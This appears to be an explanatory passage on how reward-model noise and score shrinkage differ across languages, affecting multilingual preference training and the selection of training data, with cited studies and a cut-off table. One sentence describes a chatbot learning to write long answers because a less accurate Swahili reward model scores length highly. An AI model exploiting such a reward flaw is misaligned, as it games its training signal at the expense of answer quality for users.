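In the shrinkage model described earlier, if an evaluator shrinks its scores by the right amount for its uncertainty, their spread is ρ times the spread of true quality. The scores are therefore closest together where they are least informative about quality, and training without rescaling takes smaller steps there. Dividing the scores by their spread removes this protection. Noise accounts for 19% of the variance in the rescaled rewards when ρ is 0.9 and 84% when ρ is 0.4.

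Random errors partly cancel over many prompts, so the chatbot may still improve, but more slowly. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if a reward model that is less accurate in Swahili gives higher scores to longer answers, the chatbot will learn to write long answers.

### Results of multilingual preference training

Researchers have tried several ways to train chatbots on preferences in languages with few preference pairs. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) uses a chatbot already trained on English preferences to score answers in other languages directly, without translation. It reports that a Llama 3 chatbot trained on these scores improved over successive rounds in Bengali, Swahili and Thai as well as English, so the English preferences must have carried over to some extent. The scores may still have been less accurate in Swahili than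 in English, because noisy scores can also produce gains.

A method called MPO addresses compression by training a chatbot so that the gap between its implicit rewards for better and worse answers in other languages matches the gap in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports that MPO beat standard preference training on multilingual safety tests. The benefit may not extend far beyond safety. When Guo and colleagues used MPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model averaged 28.4% on their knowledge and maths benchmarks, compared with 28.6% before any training.

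The review also describes an experiment in Singlish, where preference pairs are hard to collect. Combining ordinary fine-tuning with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) reduced toxic output by 99%. KTO data is easier to collect because each answer needs only a label of good or bad, not a paired answer. But if an evaluator assigns those labels using one cut-off for all languages, an offset in scores between languages will produce wrong labels. Training on pairs within one language avoids this problem.

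A small number of preferences in the target language may help a model considerably. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, used preference data from other languages to find a starting point from which a model could adapt quickly to a new language. With 100 preference samples in the new language, this improved win rates by up to 33.4% over other methods. The method also did better across several target languages and model sizes, including languages only distantly related to those in the original preference data.

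### Choosing the best across languages

When a reward model tells good answers from bad less well in some languages, this can also change which languages' answers a developer keeps. *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination* (Cornell and Welch, 1996) describes a similar effect in hiring. It assumes that employers judge applicants from their own group more accurately, have no preference for that group, and know that the groups are equally good. When such an employer hires the applicant who looks best from a large pool, that applicant is still likely to be from the employer's own group.

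The reason is the shrinkage described earlier, which leads a cautious employer to give fewer extreme ratings where the evidence is weaker. Suppose an equally cautious evaluator scores equally good sets of English and Swahili answers, and its estimates correlate with true quality at 0.9 in English and 0.5 in Swahili. The table shows the share of each set that it accepts at different cut-offs, measured in standard deviations of true quality from the average.

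| Cut-off | English answers accepted | Swahili answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 71% | 84% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 4.8% | 0.1% |

At the strictest cut-off, a developer who started with 1,000 answers in each language would keep about 48 in English and one in Swahili. A filter that removes only the lowest-scoring answers would instead keep more answers in Swahili than in English, because the evaluator also rarely gives Swahili answers very low scores.

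Which language has more answers accepted depends on whether the evaluator shrinks its noisy quality estimates towards the average. Without this shrinkage, Swahili scores would be more spread out than English ones. At the strictest cut-off, the evaluator would then accept 23% of the Swahili answers and 9% of the English ones, and the accepted Swahili answers would be much worse on average. Real evaluators fit the shrinkage model only loosely, so the language with more accepted answers could differ from one evaluator to another.

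Developers face this problem when they pool answers in many languages and keep the top few percent as training data. It can also arise when they use a reward model to choose among answers to a single question. In *Best-of-L*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues had a reward model rank solutions to school maths problems across languages instead of within one, which raised accuracy by up to 10 points. Most of the chosen solutions to a maths problem can be in English as long as they are right, but a training set meant to teach a chatbot Swahili would be much less useful if most of its answers were in English.
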